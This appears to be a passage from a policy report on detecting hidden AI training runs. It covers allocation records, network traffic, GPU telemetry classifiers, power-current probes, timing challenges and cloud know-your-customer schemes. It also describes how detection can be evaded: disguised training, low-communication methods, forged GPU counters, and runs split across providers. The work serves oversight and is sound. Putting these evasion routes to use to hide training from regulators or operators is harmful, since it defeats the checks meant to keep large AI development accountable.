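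Most of the evidence disappears soon after a project ends. Under Jetstream2's *Acceptable Use Policies and Research and Export Control Guidance*, the operator locks users out when an allocation expires. After 10 days it shelves their machines, which takes them off their physical hosts but keeps their disks, and after 30 days it destroys all machines, volumes and shares. Jetstream2 makes no backups, so an auditor who wants a checkpoint or a tenant's log has to ask the operator within those 30 days to preserve it.

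### What the charges measure

Jetstream2 charges one service unit per hour for each virtual processor, and higher rates for GPU machines. A machine with one A100 uses 64 units an hour, and one with four H100s uses 512. ACCESS warns that these charges continue when no GPU program is running. The four-H100 machine would use 368,640 units in a 30-day month whether it trained a model throughout or sat idle. Tenants can stop the charge by shelving the machine.

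The bill therefore measures how long a tenant reserved the hardware. For whole GPUs, this gives the same kind of upper limit on computation as a scheduler's GPU-hours. Tenants have some reason to shelve idle machines, because a project that runs out of units loses access. But people forget, and forgetting matters less to a project with a large allocation.

The limit is less reliable for virtual GPUs. Jetstream2's documentation says that a tenant's share of computing power is a minimum, so a machine with a quarter of an A100 can use more of the card when the rest is idle. A limit calculated from that quarter could be too low by a factor of four, so the upper limit should be calculated from the whole card.

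An old dispute over Jetstream's performance shows that reserved time can far exceed actual use. External reviewers had the team report how busy its processors were, as a percentage, while other systems in the national programme reported how much of the available time users had reserved. Hancock and colleagues cite two years of data from another Indiana machine, on which the percentage for processor use was often less than half the percentage for reserved time. They argued that high processor use was the wrong goal for a cloud that hosts websites and classes. They were concerned with comparing systems fairly, but the gap between reserved time and actual use also affects anyone who estimates computation from a bill.

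### How much traffic a training job creates

Suppose a tenant trains a model with 7 billion weights on eight virtual machines, using ordinary data parallelism. At two bytes per number, the gradients that the machines exchange at every step take up 14 gigabytes.

In a ring all-reduce, each machine cuts its gradients into eight pieces. The machines pass pieces to their neighbours and add them up along the way, which takes seven transfers. They then need another seven to give every machine all the finished sums. For $N$ machines and gradients of size $S$, each machine sends

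$$V = 2\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,S = 2 \times \frac{7}{8} \times 14 = 24.5 \text{ gigabytes}$$

per step. The time this takes depends on the link. The last column of the table assumes a run of 35,000 steps in which the GPUs wait for every exchange to finish.

| Network speed per machine | One exchange | 35,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 19.6 seconds | 7.9 days |
| 100 Gb/s | 2.0 seconds | 19 hours |
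| 200 Gb/s (both links of a Jetstream2 GPU host) | 1.0 second | 9.5 hours |
| 3,200 Gb/s (eight fast cards) | 0.06 seconds | 36 minutes |

A delay of 2 seconds matters less the longer the GPUs calculate between exchanges. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token. If every machine has four H100s that run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a step that processes 4 million tokens takes about 13 seconds of calculation, and the exchange adds about 15 per cent. A step of half a million tokens takes about 1.6 seconds, so the machines would spend more time exchanging gradients than calculating them.

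Jetstream2's network therefore discourages training across several machines but doesn't prevent it. A single virtual machine with four H100s could do the same 35,000 steps of 4 million tokens in about six weeks, and Graber lists no limit on how long a machine may run. Eight such machines would need about six days, but the staff would have to approve all eight.

Other evidence also suggests an advantage to using single machines. Purdue RCAC, a university computing centre, quotes a student who measured speed improvements of 40 to 50 per cent on nodes with four GPUs and credits not having to synchronise between nodes. Newer hardware may explain some of the gain. Jetstream2 (2025) reported growing demand for machines with several GPUs, and its engineers were installing new GPUs to help meet it.

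When a model is trained on a single machine, the gradients travel between the GPUs over PCIe or NVLink, not over the network. At its switches, the operator would see the training data arriving and an occasional checkpoint leaving, but not the regular traffic that would help identify training on Perlmutter. Larger models have to be split across several machines because they need more memory than one machine has. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser, so a model with 7 billion weights needs at least 112 gigabytes and fits on four H100s. A model with 30 billion weights needs at least 480 gigabytes, which is more than four H100s have.

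### A measured comparison

*Network and Storage Benchmarks for LLM Training on the Cloud* reports a 2025 test on Nebius, a commercial cloud. The test fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model with 12 billion weights, on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each. A training step took 39.8 seconds with 10 Gb/s Ethernet and 4.4 seconds with eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards in each machine. The whole 80-step test took 53 minutes with Ethernet and 7 minutes with InfiniBand.

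InfiniBand's nominal bandwidth was 320 times higher, but training ran only nine times as fast, because the GPUs' own calculations took up most of each step on InfiniBand. The slow network added about 35 seconds per step, while the formula above gives about 19 seconds for exchanging 24 gigabytes of gradients between two machines at 10 Gb/s. The benchmark's use of fully sharded data parallel probably accounts for much of the difference, since this method divides the weights among the GPUs to save memory and so has to send weights as well as gradients.

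The benchmark didn't include 100 Gb/s Ethernet. If the delay fell in proportion to the increase in speed, it would be about 3.5 seconds, and a step would take roughly 8 seconds. A tenant might accept that on a free machine, but a company paying by the hour might not. CoreWeave's *What are the bandwidth limits per instance or public IP* tells the GPU cloud's customers to use InfiniBand or an equivalent for multi-node training.

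Saving a checkpoint took 178 seconds on a drive inside the machine and 382 seconds on the provider's shared network file system. Jetstream2 has only networked storage, so a save could keep a machine's storage traffic high for several minutes, long enough to appear in readings taken once a minute.

### Training with less communication

The calculation so far assumes that machines exchange gradients at every step. Some newer methods exchange them far less often, mainly so that people can train one model on computers in different places. Links between sites usually carry less data than those within a data centre, and messages take longer to arrive. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) describes all-reduce as highly sensitive to both problems. With a delay of 30 milliseconds between neighbours, the 14 successive transfers in the eight-machine ring would add at least 0.4 seconds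 to every step, however much data the link could carry.

Douillard and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a method that reduces both costs:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and a different share of the data.
2. Each site trains its own copy for a set number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
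4. The sites average these differences. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights.
5. Every site copies the updated weights and begins again.

If $\theta$ stands for the shared weights, $\theta_k$ for the weights at site $k$ after its 500 steps and $K$ for the number of sites, the average in step 4 is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\theta - \theta_k\right).$$

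The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the method works only if averaging can bring them back together. In the original experiments, training on eight groups of GPUs with exchanges every 500 steps worked about as well as ordinary synchronised training. The models had at most 400 million weights, so the experiments couldn't show that the method would work for large models.

In the eight-machine example, an exchange every 500 steps reduces average traffic from 24.5 gigabytes to 49 megabytes per machine per step. Over the whole run, each machine would send about 1.7 terabytes instead of 860. But about every 1.8 hours, all eight machines would still send 24.5 gigabytes each at about the same time, which takes 2 seconds at 100 Gb/s. In hourly totals, an exchange could look much like somebody copying a dataset.

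Streaming DiLoCo, a later version that Google DeepMind published in 2025, exchanges different parts of the model at different times while the GPUs keep calculating, and uses fewer bits for each number. This removes most of the waiting and spreads the traffic more evenly.

Public runs have grown quickly. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a form of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. In May 2025, Nous Research began training a model with 40 billion weights over the internet, using a related method that compresses the data machines send each other. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens and describes the run as the largest of its kind. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, that run took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly eight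 times as many as INTELLECT-1.

These projects wanted to pool scattered hardware, and they announced their runs. But their methods make heavy, regular traffic a less reliable sign of training for every overseer, even when tenants use them only because their network is slow. A run that uses these methods still needs about as many GPU-hours and as much electricity, and it still writes checkpoints. An operator that looks for large training runs should therefore give more weight to GPU-hours than to traffic, and count all of a project's machines together, even if they rarely communicate. When the machines belong to different operators, no single operator can calculate the total alone.

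### Whether slow Ethernet helps the overseer

Jetstream2's network also has advantages for oversight. RDMA messages on Isambard-AI and Perlmutter bypass the kernel, and Perlmutter's counters don't record where a packet went. On Jetstream2, ordinary traffic passes through filters on the hypervisor, according to the Security FAQ. These filters have to read each packet's source and destination to apply their rules, so the operator could also log on the hypervisor how many bytes each pair of virtual machines exchanged. The tenant couldn't alter the log because it has no access to the hypervisor.

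For ordinary data-parallel training, such a log could be clearer than anything on Perlmutter. In the eight-machine example, each machine would send 24.5 gigabytes to the same neighbour about every 15 seconds for nearly six days. The log would show this ring even if the traffic were encrypted, because packets still carry addresses. The hypervisor would also record traffic between two machines on the same host, which never reaches a switch. Switch records alone would be less useful, since the same physical network also carries storage and control traffic.

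This advantage applies only to jobs that use the network heavily. A job on a single machine exchanges no gradients over the network, and one that uses DiLoCo sends much less traffic. For four H100s in one virtual machine, the server's power draw may be the best remaining measurement from outside the virtual machine. Jetstream2's hosts have small management computers on a separate network that tenants can't reach. If these report power, the operator could attribute the reading to one tenant, because a virtual machine with four H100s uses all the server's GPUs.

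Jetstream2 is also too small for the largest training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. At 40 per cent of maximum speed, one virtual machine with four H100s would need about 200 years to reach that figure. All 488 GPUs together would need more than three years even if every newer card were an H100, so Jetstream2 would be too small even with a faster interconnect.

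However, the size of a training job is a poor guide to its risk when somebody starts from an existing model. Further training of a model with 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, which a single A100 could do in around nine hours. The job would fit in the card's memory with a common technique that trains only a small set of added weights. It could teach the model to write malicious software and would use only about 600 service units.

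The operator can best learn more when a tenant requests larger machines, because staff already review those requests. They could ask what the project will train, require it to keep its training logs, and compare those logs with the hours and storage it uses. Under the acceptable-use policy, the operator could also introduce a scheduler or time limits if GPUs become scarce, though it doesn't currently expect to need them. A scheduler would give the operator a job record that tenants couldn't edit, but people who chose Jetstream2 to avoid queues would lose some of that benefit.

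## An experiment in detecting training from GPU readings

An operator that can take readings from its GPUs still has to work out which jobs are training a model. Every job in the MIT SuperCloud contest trained a neural network, so contestants never had to separate training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine basic readings, taken once a second, are enough to tell if a GPU is training a model.

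### Nine readings, once a second

The readings come from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the standard software for querying an NVIDIA GPU. They cover power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, and how much data the GPU sends and receives over PCIe. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job, and they don't include a model's weights or training data. Perlmutter's operator collects more kinds of GPU reading, but only every ten seconds.

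Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. In 867 runs they trained a model, and in 421 of those they tried to disguise the training. Another 352 runs used finished models for inference. The other 185 did not involve machine learning and included simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

The researchers divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and reduced each window to 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell in a regular rhythm. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each window. For practical use, they propose a two-stage version in which one forest separates machine learning from everything else and a second separates training from inference. The second forest ignores the absolute levels of power and memory,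 which differ between GPUs, and uses only how the readings change over time.

### Why training might look different

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect training and inference to differ. Inference needs only a forward pass, which turns the input into an output and takes about two FLOP per weight for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the gradient and takes about four more. The total is the six FLOP per weight per token used in earlier estimates. Training on a given number of tokens therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on them, and roughly three times as much energy. A tenant can move that energy use around but can't avoid it without training less.

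An overseer doesn't know how many tokens a job has processed, which weakens this argument. A GPU that trains at full power for an hour uses about as much energy as one that answers requests at full power for an hour, but the second processes more tokens. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, likewise judge that total energy puts only a weak limit on the amount of computation when an operator is trying to hide it.

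An appendix by Rahman and Tajdari supports the same conclusion. They tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, nearly all of them inference, and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, this ratio fell within the range they had measured for training. They conclude that a single snapshot of a GPU's activity can't identify training, and that a monitor has to follow the readings over time.

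### What the classifier detected

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows from all nine GPU models | 98.2% classified correctly |
| An undisguised workload that the classifier had no examples of | 97.6% on average |
| A GPU model that the classifier had no examples of, undisguised work only | 99.8–100% |
| Training on several GPUs, in disguises that the classifier had no examples of | At least 99.6% detected |

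The 98.2 per cent figure probably overstates slightly how well the classifier works. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from one run together when they split the data, which avoids a possible weakness of the MIT SuperCloud scores. But they ran each workload about nine times on average, so the classifier may have been trained on other runs of the programs it was tested on. The 97.6 per cent figure comes from leaving a whole workload out of training, which is closer to what happens when a tenant arrives with new code.

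The test on unfamiliar GPUs is encouraging for operators, who replace their hardware every few years. The classifier succeeded because it had examples from the eight other GPU models. A classifier with examples from only one consumer card was often right less than half the time on data-centre GPUs. Neither the GH200 in Isambard-AI nor the L40S in Jetstream2 was among the nine GPU models.

Disguising training makes detection less accurate. Rahman and Tajdari used their knowledge of an earlier classifier to hide training, and an updated classifier that had not seen the same kind of disguise detected it only 43 to 87 per cent of the time. Both figures are rough, because the lower is an average over three variants and the higher over eight.

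### Ten training jobs among ten thousand others

Accuracy says little about how useful an alarm is when the thing an overseer is looking for is rare. The classifier's recall (the share of training that it flagged) was 98.9 per cent. Its false-positive rate (the share of other work that it wrongly flagged) was 3.06 per cent. Suppose an overseer applies it to 10 hidden training jobs and 10,000 jobs that do no training, and gets one verdict per job. The share of alarms that are right is

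$$\frac{r\,T}{r\,T + f\,N} = \frac{0.989 \times 10}{0.989 \times 10 + 0.0306 \times 10{,}000} \approx \frac{10}{10 + 306} \approx 3\% ,$$

where $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate, $T$ the number of training jobs and $N$ the number of others. The overseer would probably find all 10 training jobs, but would have to investigate about 316 to do so.

| Training jobs among 10,000 others | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
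|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 306 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 306 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 306 | 97% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 per cent of their alarms were correct. This matches the last row because slightly more than half of their windows came from training. An overseer looking for rare violations would see a far smaller share of training windows.

The false-positive rate would have to be about thirty times lower, at about 0.1 per cent, for even half the alarms in the first row to be correct. The classifier gives each window a probability of training, so an operator can reduce false alarms by raising the probability required for an alarm, but the classifier then misses more training.

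The calculation also simplifies how the classifier would work in practice, because its error rates appear to apply to 30-second windows, not whole jobs. An hour contains 120 separate windows, so an ordinary hour-long job would raise three or four false alarms on average if one flagged window were enough to prompt an investigation. Requiring several flagged windows in a row would remove isolated mistakes, but not the repeated ones the classifier would make on a program that resembles training from start to finish. The false-alarm rate for whole jobs could therefore be much lower or higher than 3.06 per cent, depending on what the tenants run.

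On many research computers, training is a legitimate use. The classifier would correctly flag every approved training job, so the overseer would still have to pick out the unapproved ones. The example therefore suits a machine, or a group of nodes, where nobody is supposed to train models.

Other records can shorten the list of jobs before the classifier runs. For example, a scheduler already records how many GPU-hours each job held, and proposed reporting thresholds apply only to large training runs, so small jobs could be excluded. If that left the 10 hidden jobs and only 200 of the others, the same classifier would raise about six false alarms, and more than 60 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

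### How far the results reach

All the runs used a single node with at most eight GPUs, the first limitation Rahman and Tajdari list. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the classifier would handle the sixteen-node job in the earlier examples. They expect larger jobs to remain distinctive because the GPUs have to exchange so much data, but none of the nine readings directly measures network traffic between nodes. On many servers this traffic crosses PCIe on its way to the network card, so the PCIe readings might reflect it.

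Rahman and Tajdari's explanation of the multi-GPU results has a similar problem. They write that the classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of large models whose weights are divided among several GPUs. But the only traffic measured in the nine readings is PCIe traffic. The appendix mentions no NVLink measurements among the 166 numbers it lists, and elsewhere they name NVLink traffic as something a fuller monitor could add. The classifier may have detected an indirect effect, such as GPUs pausing while they wait for data. The detection rates can still be right, but the experiment doesn't show that NVLink traffic produced them.

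The number of workloads also varies within the paper. One passage lists 93 kinds of training, 40 of inference and 19 of other work, a total of 152. A table lists 16 kinds of other work, for a total of 149, and the description of the method gives 162. The appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because its catalogue lists 51 variants of disguised training while the main text gives 59. The main results depend on the number of runs, which is consistent throughout.

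It is also unclear which runs the headline result of 98.2 per cent covers. Rahman and Tajdari introduce it as a result for undisguised work, but they say in a footnote that it is based on 1,396 runs, and only 983 of their runs were undisguised. In their abstract, they describe it as a result for the whole collection, which fits these numbers better.

The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each and taking about 65 hours in total for all 1,404. Cankur and colleagues excluded jobs that short from their Perlmutter study. A real training run may last for days and pause regularly to save checkpoints or test the model, and short runs contain few such pauses.

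About two-thirds of the 537 runs without training were inference, and only 65 (12 per cent) were scientific computing. The false-positive rate therefore mostly measures how often the classifier mistakes inference for training. A university cluster operator whose tenants mainly run simulations would have to measure the rate on its own workloads before relying on the alarms.

### The cost of more detailed readings

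Rahman and Tajdari chose readings that take almost no resources to collect. They suggest adding counters for NVLink traffic and for the tensor cores, which Perlmutter's operator already records for thousands of GPUs.

WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues presented in 2026, takes much more detailed measurements using Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that programmers use to examine each small routine a GPU runs. According to Rahman and Tajdari, collecting WAVE's 24 counters adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute calculation would take between 13 and 54 minutes. An overseer could accept that delay for an occasional spot check, but not for continuous monitoring of a busy cluster.

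WAVE also has a different purpose. Its code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks whether a model answering requests is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. This would help a customer who pays for a large model and suspects the provider has substituted a smaller one. The tests cover GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three types of GPU. Rahman and Tajdari credit WAVE with identifying inference workloads 87 to 93 per cent of the time, but point out that the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with their own 98.2 per cent.

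The counters also create a problem for isolation, because an operator that has turned off NVIDIA's profiling tools to stop tenants from spying on one another would have to make the tools available to the overseer but not to tenants.

### Readings the tenant cannot alter

A classifier is no use if the person it monitors can change the readings. Rahman and Tajdari consider two people who might hide training. One is a cloud tenant who controls their own programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The other is an operator who controls all the software on the machine and wants to mislead an outside regulator.

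To monitor such an operator, they call for three protections that ordinary software can't provide. The readings have to come from hardware or firmware that the operator can't tamper with. The hardware has to sign the readings before they leave the machine, with a safeguard against replaying old ones. The machine also has to prove that it is running the agreed monitoring software, since a substitute could label everything as inference. The appendix calls the integrity of the readings a critical assumption, and the experiment didn't test any hardware that protects it.

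The cloud tenant in this experiment resembles a Perlmutter user, who runs programs on nodes where the operator controls the drivers. A Jetstream2 tenant with a whole GPU controls the driver itself, so the operator would need the same protections against the tenant that a regulator needs against a dishonest operator.

A separate power meter can partly check the power readings a GPU reports. Rahman and Tajdari connected one to a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 and compared its readings with those from NVML. Across 13 undisguised workloads, each additional watt reported by NVML came with about 0.97 watts more at the wall socket. The typical error was 38 watts, so the meter could expose a GPU that reported being idle while drawing several hundred watts, but not a small falsification. The meter also captured processor activity that the GPU readings missed.

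### Testing a GPU through an untrusted host

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. They note that even an H100 has no built-in protected log, and that someone with enough control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. The overseer instead sends the GPU a calculation and times the answer, which takes longer if other work is using the GPU.

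One of their tests is a puzzle that the GPU can solve only by guessing. If it makes $R$ guesses per second and each has a probability $p$ of being right, the average time to a solution is

$$E[t] = \frac{1}{Rp} .$$

A job that takes up half the GPU's capacity halves $R$ and doubles the average time to find a solution. Individual times vary widely because guessing involves luck, so the overseer has to average many of them. With 20 solutions, the average is still uncertain by about 22 per cent. A second test uses a chain of calculations that the GPU has to do in order, which gives steadier times. A third uses matrix multiplications that occupy the tensor cores.

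The most practical of the four tests measures memory instead of speed:

1. The overseer fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, which can't be compressed.
2. At an unpredictable moment, the overseer sends a fresh random number.
3. The GPU combines that number with data from scattered places in the block and returns a short result.
4. The overseer checks that the result is correct and arrived in time.

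If the GPU has moved the block into the host's memory to make room for something else, it has to fetch the data over PCIe. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, the fetch added more than 350 milliseconds. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model with 72 billion weights at the same time, part of the block no longer fitted in the GPU's memory and the answers slowed noticeably.

This test barely affected power use or the speed of a legitimate model, whereas the tests that run continuously slowed the model and used more electricity. But the block takes up most of the GPU's memory. On an 80-gigabyte card it would leave the tenant 20 gigabytes, too little for many of the jobs people rent such cards for. The test therefore seems better suited to GPUs that are supposed to be idle, where an overseer could use the block to keep large models out.

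Monfared and colleagues don't give false-alarm or detection rates, and they leave the choice of time limits to future work. Their experiments ran the tests alongside language models answering requests, although Rahman and Tajdari cite the work under another title that refers to detecting training. A slow answer shows that something else is using the GPU, which could be training or inference.

### Measuring the current from outside

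An overseer can also avoid relying on the host's software by measuring the electricity that reaches each GPU. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that a classifier using such measurements identified training with 97 per cent accuracy on families of models it had not seen. The classifier comes from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

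Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The operator controls the GPU's software but has no access to the probe. Kimpson gave the detector recordings of the work that the operator had declared, which was one small model reading prompts, generating answers or sitting idle, but no examples of training. The detector raised an alarm when the current looked different from those recordings. In a test on a separate day, it caught all 188 hidden stretches of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

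That false-alarm rate is uncertain because the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. If the same rate held for each of Jetstream2's 488 GPUs, staff would receive about 55 false alarms an hour.

An alarm in this set-up means only that the GPU is doing something its operator didn't declare. The alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

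The same experiment shows why a classifier's published accuracy may not carry over to new work. Kimpson applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had released to the new recordings. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4 per cent of those windows, but missed an entire hidden training run. An operator could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which error to expect. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses different readings and far more varied examples, so it may do better, but operators would have to test it on their own tenants' ordinary jobs to find out.

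Comparing GPU readings with recordings of declared work removes the need for examples of hidden training, but the recordings have to include everything the operator declares and nothing else. When Kimpson left out idle time, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. Recordings also go out of date. With a short recording from one session, the detector flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. The method therefore suits a machine that does a few fixed things, such as running a finished model for the public. On a university cluster, where thousands of tenants keep changing their code, the operator would constantly have to make new recordings and supervise each one to make sure nobody was training during it.

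## Cloud providers as overseers of their customers

A training detector is of little use unless somebody can identify the customer, ask what the job is for and stop it if necessary. When a developer rents its computers, the company renting them out can do much of this. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose making this a legal duty. They call the operator a compute provider and its tenants customers. The proposal covers only customers who use enough computation to train or run frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

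Governments already use private companies as intermediaries in this way. Airlines have to check passengers' identities and turn some people away, and banks have to report suspicious transfers. AI regulators often rely on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues argue that developers have growing reasons to obscure their results. Regulators could compare those reports with a cloud provider's records.

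### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues want providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Providers already do part of each job.

| Role | What providers already have | What the role would add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards, firewalls, separation between customers | Stricter standards wherever frontier models are trained or stored | Current defences probably wouldn't stop a state-backed attacker |
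| Record keeper | Names, payment details, chips and hours billed, power and network readings | A duty to keep the relevant records and produce them when the law requires | Customers can falsify some identity details |
| Verifier | The same records, and sometimes GPU readings | Active checks on who the customer is, whether a job is training and how much computation it used | Providers can't check the data or code without seeing them |
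| Enforcer | Control over accounts and hardware | A duty to refuse, slow or suspend access when a customer breaks a rule | Providers can close an account but can't reliably recognise a particular model |

Billing data is the hardest of these records to falsify. A customer may give a false name, but Heim and colleagues think it would be very difficult or impossible to alter the record of which chips she rented and for how long. She could change a job to distort the power and network readings, though this would probably slow training. Providers don't normally inspect customers' code or data. A research cloud may have fewer of these records than a commercial one. Jetstream2's operator has billing records but no GPU readings from machines with whole GPUs, so it could keep records much more easily than it could verify what its tenants run.

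Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers keep most records themselves and give them to the government only when a warrant or a specific law requires it. They would reserve routine reporting for cases such as very large training runs.

Verification starts from the customer's account of the work. A developer might say it used its GPUs to train several small models, none large enough to fall under a reporting rule. The provider would compare this claim with the hours, power and network traffic on record, and investigate if they didn't match. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers gather labelled examples of jobs on each type of large cluster they rent out, then use them to set simple thresholds or train a classifier. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

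A provider could act as an enforcer before a job starts by refusing to supply the GPUs for a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. It could also limit a suspicious job while staff investigated it, much as a bank holds a payment.

These duties would put a provider in an awkward position, because it would have to monitor its largest customers, whose business it most needs to keep. Several leading developers also own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, which would close a loophole, but the regulator would then rely on records from the company it is inspecting.

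### Customer checks modelled on banking

The identity checks come from an earlier proposal by two of the same researchers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the rules that require banks to establish who their clients are. A provider would record a company's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, then check these details against official registers. It would also ask in general terms what the customer wanted the computers for.

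These checks would apply only above a set amount of computation, initially about as much as it took to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total computation without looking at her work. Egan and Heim recommend warning customers at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect this to happen rarely, because anyone who needs thousands of GPUs usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff in advance.

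Cloud providers would also need to report some customers to the government. Egan and Heim suggest looking for names on sanctions lists, money from an unclear source and requests for far more computation than current leading models need.

A customer's total compute use gives only a rough idea of how much went into training any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times what the final training run needs, because developers run many trials first. A customer who had used $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP might therefore have trained a model with between $5 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP.

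The history of banking suggests that such rules achieve little without penalties. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim describe how a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led to more evasion by customers.

### What allocation records can rule out

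An operator can apply the formula used earlier for Perlmutter's jobs to any tenant whose allocation it knows:

$$C = n \times P \times u \times t ,$$

where $n$ chips, each with peak speed $P$, run at utilisation $u$ for time $t$. Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate when the operator assumes the utilisation, and an empirical one when it uses readings from the hardware.

Four A100s, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, run at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days and perform

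$$4 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (2.592 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP} .$$

The same calculation for 360 A100s, as many as Jetstream2 has, gives about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$.

Utilisation here means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. The share of time the chip is busy can be much higher when the job waits for data from memory.

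These totals can be compared with two legal thresholds. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP for systemic risk. In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The table compares four sets of hardware with the EU threshold, assuming that each of Isambard-AI's superchips performs 990 trillion operations per second.

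| Hardware | 30 days at 40% | 30 days at full speed | Time to reach $10^{25}$ at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A100s (one Jetstream2 node) | $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ | About 635 years |
| 360 A100s (all of Jetstream2's) | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 7 years |
| 7,168 A100s (all of Perlmutter's) | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 4 months |
| 5,448 superchips (all of Isambard-AI) | $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 54 days |

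An operator who wants to rule out a training run above a threshold should use the full-speed column, because the 40 per cent figure is an assumption and a skilled team might exceed it. Even at full speed, 360 A100s would need almost three years to reach the EU threshold and about 28 years to reach the American one. Jetstream2's operators can therefore tell from allocation records alone that no tenant used the system's A100s to train a model from scratch above either threshold in a month, whatever ran inside the virtual machines.

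Isambard-AI as a whole could cross the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in less than two months, but a single project probably couldn't cross it. The largest national allocation, a million GPU-hours, comes to about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at full speed. If the project used 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast, the maximum would be about $7 \times 10^{24}$, so it would still need more than one allocation to reach the threshold.

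None of these machines could reach the $10^{26}$ threshold in an ordinary training period. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second per chip, the formula gives about 38,000, so they may have assumed a lower peak speed. Even 38,000 is seven times the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

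Allocation records can't rule out further training of an existing model. Four A100s could repeat the earlier example with a 7-billion-weight model about 300 times in a month. The records also can't show whether a tenant's job was part of a larger run that continued elsewhere.

### Work divided between accounts or providers

A reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their deposits, a practice known as structuring. Similarly, in compute structuring, a developer divides a large training run among several accounts or providers so that the computation on each stays below the reporting threshold.

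A provider can check whether several accounts belong to one customer, as many already do to prevent fraud. Work split between providers is harder to detect because each provider has only part of the record. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, but competitors who exchange details about their customers may break US antitrust law. The US authorities have said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim hope for similar guidance on sharing customer information. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the other names.

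A more detailed scheme comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each provider checks its customers' identities and asks what their jobs are for.
2. It records each job's total computation, its rate of computation and the bandwidth between its nodes.
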